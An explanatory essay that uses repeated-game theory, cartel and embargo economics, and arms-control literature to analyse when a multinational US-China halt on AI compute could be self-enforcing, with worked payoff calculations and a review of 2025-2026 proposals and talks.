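# Repeated games, cartel stability and the durability of a multinational halt on AI compute

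## What does a halt on AI compute have in common with a cartel?

A cartel is a group of rival sellers who agree to restrict output or hold up prices. An embargo is an agreement among states not to sell some or all goods to a target, usually another state. A compute halt is an agreement among states to stop, or cap, the use of compute for developing more capable AI. Compute here means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. The compute halt is a recent proposal, but it can be studied alongside cartels and embargoes, which are old, because its members would face much the same temptation to cheat.

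Each member of a cartel, an embargo or a compute halt gains if all members hold back, and gains more if it cheats while the others hold back. Two cement makers that agree to charge a high price both earn more than they did when they competed, but either could earn still more by secretly offering one large customer a discount and taking the order from its rival. A state in an embargo is in a similar position when one of its companies could sell to the target through a middleman, and so is a state in a compute halt that could keep training a stronger model in an undeclared data centre.

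Neither a cartel nor a halt on AI compute can rely on a court to punish members who cheat. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act makes price-fixing agreements illegal, so a cartel can hardly sue to enforce one. States can sign treaties, but no court or police force can compel a great power to switch off its data centres. Such agreements therefore last only if the members have their own reasons to keep them, and the theory of repeated games is an attempt to work out what those reasons could be.

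### The game in a single period

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard model of this problem has two players, here states A and B, which have agreed to hold back. Each decides whether to comply or cheat without seeing the other's decision. A member gets C when all comply, T when it alone cheats, N when there is no agreement (or nobody keeps it), and S when it complies while another cheats. Let T = 5, C = 3, N = 1 and S = 0. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

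| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had complied. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

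The only Nash equilibrium in this table is for both states to cheat. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Mutual compliance is not an equilibrium because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by cheating while the other complies. Understanding this does not remove the incentive to cheat, and neither does a signed promise unless it changes one of the payoffs.

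The numbers are invented. In a single period only their order matters (T > C > N > S), but their sizes also matter once the game repeats. Rival powers may not rank the outcomes of an AI race in this order. A government convinced that a secret AI project could kill its own citizens might rank T well below C.

### What repetition changes

Cartels and embargoes can last for years, so their members face the same choice many times, and each can base its conduct next year on what the others did this year. A member following a trigger strategy complies until it observes a breach, then punishes it, either for a set time or forever. Suppose B will stop complying for good if A cheats. By cheating, A gets 5 instead of 3 in one period, then 1 instead of 3 in every later period.

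Whether the single gain outweighs the string of losses depends on how much A cares about later periods. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a member puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period counts as 2.7 today, and a payoff of 3 the period after counts as 2.43. A payoff of 3 in every period forever, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. With δ = 0.5, the same stream is worth 6. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the game will stop, for instance because a government expects to lose power. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) note in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, a survey of the economics of collusion, that a shorter delay between rounds can have the same effect as greater patience.

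An agreement is self-enforcing if, even without an outside enforcer, each member prefers to keep it given how the others would respond to a breach. According to Green and colleagues, that response must be severe enough to deter cheating, and carrying it out must be in the other members' own interest once a breach has happened.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If A expects B to cheat in every period, A can do no better than cheat as well, so permanent cheating remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers, and in that model mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, even where the two could sustain a pause. The theory identifies agreements that could last but does not explain how mistrustful rivals would settle on one.

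### From secret discounts to arms control

Much of this reasoning comes from the study of cartels. Green and colleagues trace the central problem to a 1964 article by the economist George Stigler. When firms succeed in raising a price, they create a reason to undercut it, and the sensible way to do that is to offer secret discounts. A cartel therefore needs ways to set prices, divide up the market, and catch and punish cheats.

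A cartel needs less of this machinery when its members can easily see what the others are doing. In an example that Green and colleagues take from the literature, two petrol stations display their prices and can change them instantly. Each can see and match the other's price cut at once, so a cut gains little, and the price can stay high without the owners ever talking. Green and colleagues think such cases are rare. Canada's Competition Bureau found that petrol retailers there had been phoning one another to agree on the pump price and when to raise it.

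The mathematical proofs, known as "folk theorems", came after Stigler. They show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperative outcomes in a repeated game, which for a cartel include the price a monopolist would charge. Green and colleagues credit the first one to Friedman, citing his 1977 work, and note that it assumed perfectly patient players with perfect information. Later versions assume much less about information but still require players to be almost perfectly patient.

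International relations scholars have studied a similar problem, because states also have to keep agreements without a court to enforce them. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. In the 1980s Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane examined when such cooperation occurs. Gan cites their 1985 article for the claim that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few, and adds that a pause between two leading AI powers would have both features. This is a reason for some optimism about reaching a deal, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat on one.

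### What a compute halt would prohibit

Proposals for a halt target compute because inspectors can count it. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that compute is a measurable input that every developer of a leading model needs, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of this kind, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

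*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation with the aim stated in the title. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and sets most of its limits in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of the arithmetic steps in a training run. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

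| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Running a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are low. By the figures in the draft, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could lawfully repeat a run of that size, although people could keep using existing models. The limit on clusters backs up the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at full rated speed they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

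Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities, and allow monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list. They propose this because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of three each year on the trend they cite. After three years at that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what had once taken 2.7 × 10²⁵. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Scher and colleagues describe their thresholds as best guesses and say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

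The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different scheme in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, that the group recommends but does not predict. According to Gan's summary, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by a writer who contributed to *AI 2040*, explains how the deal would work. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Meanwhile, companies keep training stronger models under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate.

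That ceiling is the nearest thing in either proposal to a cartel's quota. Like the members of a cartel, the parties must also agree on the number. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical reply to Plan A, objects that the plan details how to make compute visible but contains no procedure for taking decisions. The MIRI draft has one, but its consensus rule lets either power block a change to the limits. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him.

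### Where a halt differs from a cartel

A cartel's profits go to its individual members, who can divide the market to favour those who comply. An embargo's benefit is a weaker adversary, which every member enjoys, including one that has been secretly selling to the target. A compute halt is more like an embargo in this respect. If it lowers the risk of a catastrophe, it does so for everyone, including cheats and non-members, so each state can hope to benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself. That incentive is limited, because a cheat whose secret project goes wrong suffers along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues try to give members a private benefit by allowing only parties to their proposed agreement to own or operate the AI chips that would be dangerous without supervision.

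Punishment works differently too. A cartel punishes by lowering prices, which costs the cheat money and gives customers cheaper goods. If the members of an embargo respond to a breach by abandoning it, the target gets the goods they meant to deny it. Abandoning a compute halt restarts the race that its members feared, possibly at a higher speed. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo pointed out that the world's stock of compute would keep growing during a pause, so a resumed race might use ten or even a hundred times as much. In the terms of the game, N could be lower after a broken halt than before it. He proposes that the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal if the deal collapses, but it would be hard to get governments that have just fallen out to do this.

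The largest difference may be in what a cheater gains. A firm that undercuts a cartel gains extra sales until its rivals notice and cut their own prices. A longer detection lag (L), the time between the start of cheating and its discovery, makes cheating more profitable, but the rivals can still respond once they discover it. A state that cheats on a compute halt may be seeking a lasting lead. A breakout is a secret or sudden resumption of halted AI development that aims at a decisive advantage, and if it succeeds, there may be no later period in which anyone can punish it. The other members can stop it only within the response window, the time in which they can detect a breach and act before the cheater's advantage becomes impossible to undo. Nobody knows how long that window would be or how decisive the lead would be, and much of the disagreement about compute halts comes from different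 guesses about both.

### Talks and calls for restraint in 2026

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Kokotajlo's group had asked for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. A standard objection to proposals to pace AI development, for which Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among others, is that a government that restrains its own industry may lose its lead to a foreign one. Taking that lead is the payoff for a country that does not restrain its industry. S. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Gan's model gives twelve months for a rival that starts six months behind, because a follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes. However, Gan took the twelve-month figure from the AI Futures Project as a target when setting up the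 model, so it is not an independent check.

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk, setting up a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes near-identical statements from the two governments, which also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

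The accord in that headline is more like an embargo. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Washington had earlier said that the initiative behind the accord was not meant to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

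Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to an interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement does not limit the compute that either country may use to train its next model. In late November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development. Trump had already said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

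## When does the threat of retaliation keep members from cheating?

A short calculation shows how patient a member must be for the threat of retaliation to deter it from cheating. The calculation is simplest for the grim trigger, a trigger strategy whose punishment lasts forever, though few governments would want to follow such a harsh rule. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used the grim trigger to explain how rivals could cooperate without a binding contract.

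### The condition for compliance

Suppose B follows the grim trigger and A is deciding whether to cheat. If A complies forever, it gets C in every period, which is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

If A cheats now, it gets T once. B then stops complying, A's best reply is to stop as well, and A gets N in every later period. That is worth

T + δN + δ²N + … = T + δN/(1 − δ).

Complying pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δN, and rearranging gives

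δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − N).

With T = 5, C = 3 and N = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so A complies if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5. At δ = 0.4, complying is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. A cannot do better by cheating later, because every period looks the same. B faces the same choice, so if δ is at least 0.5, it is an equilibrium for both to play grim trigger.

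The table changes one payoff at a time by one unit.

| | T | C | N | Lowest δ at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Larger gain from cheating | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Better cooperative payoff | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Worse breakdown | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 |

A better cooperative payoff has the largest effect because it both reduces what A gains today by cheating (T − C) and increases what A loses in every later period (C − N). A worse breakdown only increases the later loss. If a resumed AI race would be more dangerous than the original one, as Kokotajlo suggests, N is lower and a halt is easier to keep, provided each state believes the other would resume.

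A larger gain from cheating raises the threshold towards 1 without reaching it. Even with T = 101, a δ of 0.98 is enough to deter cheating. So in this model, sufficient patience can deter cheating however large the gain, as long as the gain lasts for only one period.

Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, get the same threshold of 0.5 for two firms that sell an identical product. While both keep the price high, each earns half of the joint profit. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes all of it for one period, but the price war that follows leaves both with nothing. If δ reflects only the interest rate, the firms can sustain the high price at any rate up to 100 per cent per period. Interest rates are rarely near that, so they alone are unlikely to lead either firm to cheat. The risk that the relationship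 will end for other reasons is more serious. A state that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, and sees a 20 per cent chance each year that the agreement will collapse for unrelated reasons, has a δ of about 0.76.

### When cheating goes unnoticed

So far A has enjoyed only one period of cheating before B responds. Suppose instead that B needs L periods to discover the breach, responds at once when it does, and complies in the meantime. A now collects T for L periods and N after that, so cheating is worth

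T(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ) + δ^L × N/(1 − δ).

Comparing this with C/(1 − δ) gives a new condition:

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − N).

The right-hand side is the same as before, but δ^L shrinks with each extra period of delay. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, δ^L must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.95, the agreement can hold with a lag of up to 13 periods, since 0.95¹³ is 0.51 and 0.95¹⁴ is 0.49. At δ = 0.8, it can hold with a lag of only up to 3 periods.

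The one-unit changes in the table also affect the longest tolerable lag, which is 13 periods at δ = 0.95 without them. The larger gain from cheating cuts it to 9, the worse breakdown raises it to 17, and the better cooperative payoff raises it to 27. Improving the deal for members can therefore at least partly make up for weak inspection.

*Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) reaches the same condition for L = 2. It examines a "delayed" grim trigger, which responds to what the players did two periods earlier, and its threshold is the square root of (T − C)/(T − N). For the payoffs used here, the delay raises the lowest δ that deters cheating from 0.5 to 0.71.

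The political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to states in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his model, time runs continuously and each state discounts the future at a rate r. In the symbols used here, his condition is that the lag cannot exceed ln[(T − N)/(T − C)]/r. He chose the grim trigger for convenience and says that none of his substantive results depends critically on it. Each state must meet the condition separately, so the state with the worse share of the deal sets the limit. Fearon points out that if detection and response were instant, cheating would bring no short-term gain and there would be no enforcement problem.

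### Frequent dealings and large, rare orders

Ivaldi and colleagues also consider firms that meet in the market only once every k periods, or that fix their prices for k periods. In both cases the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.5^(1/k), which is 0.84 for k = 4 and 0.94 for k = 12. A firm that cheats keeps its gain until its rival can next respond, so infrequent meetings or price changes have the same effect as slow detection.

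Frequent dealings help because they allow an earlier response, but they do not make anyone more patient. A state with an annual δ of 0.8 can tolerate a lag of about three years. Measured in months, its δ is about 0.98 and its longest tolerable lag is 37 months, which is still about three years. With monthly contact, however, the other side might respond after one month. If the parties checked on each other only every four years, this state would cheat, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41.

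Buyers can use this against a cartel. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government, which bought vaccines in bulk to undermine collusion among suppliers. Bulk buying gave each supplier more to gain from undercutting its rivals in any one auction and delayed the next auction, where those rivals could retaliate.

The size of an order matters only relative to what comes after it. If every order becomes ten times as large and they arrive just as often, the gain from cheating and the later losses grow together, and the condition for compliance does not change. A single exceptional order makes cheating harder to deter. If cheating on it brings ten times the usual gain, 20 instead of 2, while the loss in each later period is still 2, the lowest δ at which a member complies rises from 0.5 to 0.91. An embargo would face this problem if its target offered one company an unusually large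 contract, and a compute halt would face it if a government valued a single forbidden training run more than years of mutual restraint.

### The time to detect and the time to respond

Discovering a breach does not end it. The other members still have to agree on what happened, decide what to do and then do it, and the cheat goes on collecting T in the meantime. If they need M periods for this after they discover the breach, the condition becomes

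δ^(L+M) ≥ (T − C)/(T − N).

At δ = 0.8, members must detect a breach and respond to it within three periods for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating. If detection and response take two periods each, the total is four and the threat fails. Better inspection can shorten only the time to detection. If members argued for four periods before responding, the threat would fail even if inspectors discovered every breach immediately.

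Slow retaliation may be a particular problem for compute halts. A firm in a cartel can cut its price within days, but a state that has complied with a halt may need to reassemble research teams, free up chips and restart training before its retaliation harms the cheater. Keeping those resources ready would shorten M but would also make it easier for that state to cheat.

News of a breach also takes time to spread. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025), two sides play a prisoner's dilemma at each of n locations, and an alarm raised at one location can take up to τ rounds to reach the rest. The longer the alarm takes, the fewer rounds remain in which to punish the cheater. When τ approaches n, cooperation becomes harder or even impossible. Ivaldi and colleagues similarly argue that even detailed industry statistics on each firm's prices may not help a cartel if they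 come out after a long delay.

### When the cheat keeps its lead

The lag condition assumes that discovery returns the cheater to N. That is reasonable for secret discounts, but a state that secretly trains a stronger model keeps the model, and perhaps a lead, after others find out.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how such a lead could arise. Two firms can advance their AI capabilities at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Pacing means advancing together at speed g. If each firm learns of the other's progress only after a lag of L, a cheat can work at full speed for that long without a response, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and a lag of one year, the lead equals six months of work at full speed. The rival can then start racing too, but neither firm can go faster than 1, so the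 rival cannot close the gap as long as the cheat keeps racing. The cheat goes on earning higher profits until a disaster ends the game for both.

The repeated game can represent this with one more term. Let the cheat's lead be worth K in every period after discovery, so that it then gets N + K instead of N. The condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − N − K).

The table gives the longest tolerable lag, in periods, for the payoffs 5, 3 and 1. In the last column, the lead grows with the time spent cheating, as in Fudenberg and Koh, but the rate of 0.25 is invented.

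| δ | No lasting lead | Lead worth 1 per period | Lead worth 0.25 per period for each period of undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 40 | 7 |

Patience does much less to protect the agreement if the lead never fades. With no lasting lead, raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 extends the tolerable lag from 13 periods to 68. With a permanent lead that grows during the cheating, the same change extends it only from 5 to 7. After eight undetected periods the lead is worth 2 per period, so the cheating state gets 1 + 2 = 3 even while the other state is punishing it. It would get the same amount by complying, and it has already collected 5 in each of those eight periods, so no δ below 1 would deter it. A patient state may even find a permanent lead more attractive than an impatient state would, because it cares more about the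 later years in which it would have that lead.

These figures depend heavily on whether the lead lasts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because both firms have the same top speed. In Gan's model the follower learns from the leader, so the gap shrinks, which would put the tolerable lag somewhere between the columns. A lead that let one state block its rival's progress altogether would be worse than anything in the table. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

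### What the folk theorem proves

The grim-trigger condition covers only the agreement in which both states always comply, but folk theorems cover a much larger set of agreements. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) restates Friedman's version. If an outcome gives every player more than an equilibrium of the single-period game does, players who discount the future only slightly can sustain it by threatening to return to that equilibrium. Unlike the version that Green and colleagues described, this one does not require players to be perfectly patient.

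The general theorem covers any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that lowest payoff is 1 for each state, because either can get at least 1 by cheating, whatever the other does. Mutual compliance gives each state 3, but many other arrangements also give both more than 1. Suppose the two states agree that A will always comply and that B may cheat in every fifth period. B then averages 3.4 per period and A averages 2.4. A would prefer an equal deal, but 2.4 is better than the 1 it would get if the agreement collapsed, so a sufficiently patient A would accept the deal. Deals that favour A are possible for the same reason.

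Many equilibria can become possible at once when players reach a certain level of patience. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cheating in every period is the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, many others appear, including permanent cooperation. For three or more players, they add a technical condition that allows the group to reward members for carrying out a punishment.

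The theorem also needs a game with no known last period. If A and B both know that their agreement ends in year ten, neither has anything to lose by cheating in that year. Both therefore expect cheating in year ten whatever happens in year nine, so they have no reason to comply in year nine either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a long game with a fixed end can still support cooperation if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "irrational", meaning that it would carry out threats even if doing so left it worse off. A compute halt with a published expiry date would be open to this unravelling unless its members expected that they could still penalise one another in some other way afterwards.

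The theorem does not determine which equilibrium players will choose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, both racing and pacing are equilibria when the risk of disaster is in a middle range. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Fudenberg and Maskin's own 1993 complaint that the theory "does not make sharp predictions".

Experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas suggest that the theory is better at ruling cooperation out than at predicting it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007) reported that as people gained experience, cooperation declined in games where it could not be an equilibrium, but did not always increase in games where it could. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) combined data from many experiments and found that cooperation was more likely where it could be an equilibrium.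 The subjects were not governments, so this is weak evidence about treaties, but it supports treating the grim-trigger condition as a minimum requirement.

### Sustaining an understanding and reaching one

Players may fail to cooperate even when they could, partly because each must trust the other at the start. The grim-trigger condition leaves out S, the payoff for complying while the other cheats, because it is derived on the assumption that B complies. Suppose A is unsure whether B will follow the grim trigger or cheat from the first period. With δ = 0.6 and S = 0, A does better to start by complying only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that B will too. If S falls to −5, A needs to be 86 per cent confident. The grim-trigger condition holds in both cases, since 0.6 is above 0.5, but in the second a moderately suspicious A would never start complying. Greater patience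 lowers the confidence A needs, to 6 per cent with δ = 0.9 and S = 0. S could be very low for a government that fears being the only one to stop while its rival builds a decisive lead.

The economist Joseph Farrell thinks his profession has neglected this problem. Farrell (2023) explains in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"* that almost all game theory starts from a complete description of how everyone will play, then checks whether anyone would want to depart from it. The theory therefore assumes the players' common understanding rather than deriving it. Farrell suspects that reaching such an understanding is usually harder than sustaining it, which would explain why the models so often imply that firms could share a monopoly profit even in markets with many competitors.

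Trigger strategies make this worse because the triggers have to match. In Farrell's example, one firm will start a price war if anyone charges less than $100, and its rival will if anyone charges less than $101. The first firm charges $100 in good faith, and its rival takes this as cheating and starts a price war after one period. Farrell compares trigger strategies to mutual assured destruction, a powerful deterrent that can easily go wrong. He thinks they dominate the textbooks partly because they are useful in proofs, and notes that firms could often achieve the same prices by matching each other's cuts.

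States negotiating a compute halt can spend years defining a breach and write the definition down. This is a large advantage over firms, which competition law tries to stop from discussing prices. Even so, governments could differ on what triggers retaliation. If one government thought that a limit on training covered only the final run, and another also counted the experiments leading up to it, the first could unintentionally exceed the limit as the second understood it. Ivaldi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about firms when they ask whether a Christmas promotion is within the spirit of tacit collusion.

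Fearon argues that states have to bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt before they can enforce one, and that patience prolongs this bargaining. In his model, two states each prefer a different deal and wait for the other to give in. Suppose one deal is worth 0.7 to the first state and 0.3 to the second, the other deal reverses these values, and each state loses 0.5 a year without a deal. If neither gives in at once, his formula gives an expected delay of 2.5 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and 5 years at 5 per cent. Halving the discount rate doubles the lag at which an agreement could still hold, but it also doubles the expected wait for one.

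A longer future can be harmful for another reason if the balance of power is changing. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley studies a game in which players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength shifts. His model predicts worse results when further rounds are more likely, because a player has more reason to worry about how an opponent that grows stronger will use its strength later. AI could cause such a shift, so the patience that helps enforce a halt may not help the parties agree on one.

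Fearon also concludes that states have no reason to bargain hard over the terms of a deal they expect to be unenforceable, and that one of them may sign with no intention of complying. Long disputes over the exact limits in a compute halt would therefore be somewhat hopeful, since they would suggest that both sides expected the limits to bind. An agreement that comes easily and has no announced means of monitoring, such as the one between Trump and Xi on military AI, provides little evidence either way.

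## Would members carry out the punishment?

The grim-trigger condition assumes that B stops complying once A has cheated. By then punishment cannot undo the breach, and it may hurt B as well. If A expects B to keep complying anyway, the threat does not deter A.

The formal test of whether a threat would be carried out is subgame perfection. A subgame is whatever remains of a game after a particular history, such as A cheating in year three. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are best replies to one another in every subgame, including those nobody expects to reach. This means that no single player would want to back out of a threat when the time came to carry it out (Farrell and Maskin 1989, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*).

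The grim trigger passes this test. With the same payoffs (T = 5, C = 3, N = 1 and S = 0), B expects A to cheat in every period after a breach, so B gets 1 by cheating too and 0 by complying. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, can fail it, as the economist Scott Barrett notes in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). Suppose A cheats once and then returns to tit-for-tat. B copies the breach in the next period, A copies B's in the one after, and they take turns cheating forever. B then alternates between 5 and 0, but could get 3 in every period by overlooking the first breach, which is better for B if δ is above two-thirds.

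### Short and severe punishments

A punishment does not have to last forever to deter cheating. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, describes a strategy as a planned path of play plus a punishment for any departure from it. A player who refuses to take part in a punishment can also be punished.

Abreu studied which punishments deter best when all firms in a cartel suffer equally. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) quotes him describing the best two-phase punishment as a stick followed by a carrot. The stick is a short period that can be worse for the firms than ordinary competition, and the carrot is a return to the most profitable cooperation that such punishments can sustain.

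Suppose two firms with the payoffs above can also fight a price war, in which they sell below cost and get −2 each. A firm that sits out the war sells nothing and gets 0. Under a "stick and carrot" strategy, the firms respond to any breach by fighting for one period and then cooperating again, but if either sits out, they must fight in the next period instead. At δ = 0.45, complying forever is worth 5.5. Cheating is worth 5.8 under the grim trigger, so that threat fails to deter it. Under the stick and carrot, cheating is worth only 5.2, so the firms comply. They would also go through with the war, since joining it is worth 0.45 and sitting it out, which delays the return to cooperation, is worth 0.20.

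This works only if the members have a punishment that is worse than having no agreement and can be ended on schedule. Without the price war, the grim trigger is already the harshest punishment available, because it holds the cheat to the lowest payoff the other player can force on it. A compute halt has trouble meeting the second requirement. Firms can end a price war by raising their prices, but the trained models and better methods from a burst of AI development remain after the punishment ends.

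### The temptation to forgive

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one player would abandon alone, but the players might still agree to abandon a threat. Under the grim trigger, A and B each get 1 per period after a breach, though they could each get 3 by resuming cooperation. Farrell and Maskin think that players who can talk will probably agree to resume it. They consider the usual theory inconsistent because it assumes that players believe cooperation can last, yet give it up because one of them once cheated. But if A knows that B will forgive a breach, A has no reason to comply.

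Farrell and Maskin therefore look for renegotiation-proof agreements. The weaker version of this condition requires that an agreement never put the players in a situation that is worse for all of them than another situation the same agreement could produce. The grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the cooperative phase to the punishment phase. A punishment can pass if it hurts the cheat and benefits the punisher.

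In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater can do penance. After A cheats, A complies for a set number of periods while B cheats, so A gets 0 per period and B gets 5. B has no reason to forgive A early, and A accepts the penance because refusing would restart it. One period of penance deters cheating if δ is at least 0.67. Two periods lower the threshold to 0.58, but three raise it to 0.69, because a less patient A would rather keep cheating for 1 per period than complete the penance. All three thresholds are above the grim trigger's 0.5.

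Cooperation between two patient players can usually survive renegotiation. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost every two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that meets the weaker condition if the players are patient enough. However, the players may have to share the gains more equally. In Farrell and Maskin's example of two firms that compete on price, each needs almost a third of the joint profit for full collusion to survive renegotiation. If the firms compete on quantity, each needs more than a ninth. Lopsided deals fail because, to punish its rival, the favoured firm would have to push the rival's small profit even lower without giving up any of its own large profit.

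Penance would be awkward in a compute halt because the loyal state would train stronger models for a while and the cheat would not. That might restore the balance after a small breach, but it would add to the danger the halt was meant to reduce, and the cheat would have to allow it.

Cartels may have an advantage over governments in carrying out punishments. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that the Sherman Act may help firms collude by making meetings costly, but not very costly. Firms could still risk one meeting to set up a cartel, but the cost might deter them from meeting again to forgive a cheat. Governments can meet again without facing that deterrent.

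The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) reports laboratory experiments in which the chance to renegotiate made collusion easier, contrary to some predictions. The most effective messages were credible threats to punish cheating, made before play began. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on notes from the weekly meetings of an American sugar-refining cartel, where members discussed whether anyone had cheated. Some had, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent. So cooperation can survive some forgiveness, though neither study involved a breach that might give one side a permanent lead.

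### Barrett's limit on deep treaties

Barrett requires environmental treaties to be renegotiation-proof because diplomats can meet whenever they like. In the simplest version of his model, each of n countries chooses whether to cut its pollution. A country that cuts pays a cost x and gives every country, itself included, a benefit y. Since x is larger than y, no country gains by cutting alone. If all of them cut, each gets ny − x.

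Barrett uses a punishment called "Getting Even", which is a form of penance. A country that cheats for one period must then cut its pollution for one period while the others do not. During that period each of the others gets y, from the cheat's cut, and pays nothing. If they forgave the cheat and resumed their own cuts, each would get ny − x. They prefer to punish only if y ≥ ny − x, which gives

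n ≤ 1 + x/y.

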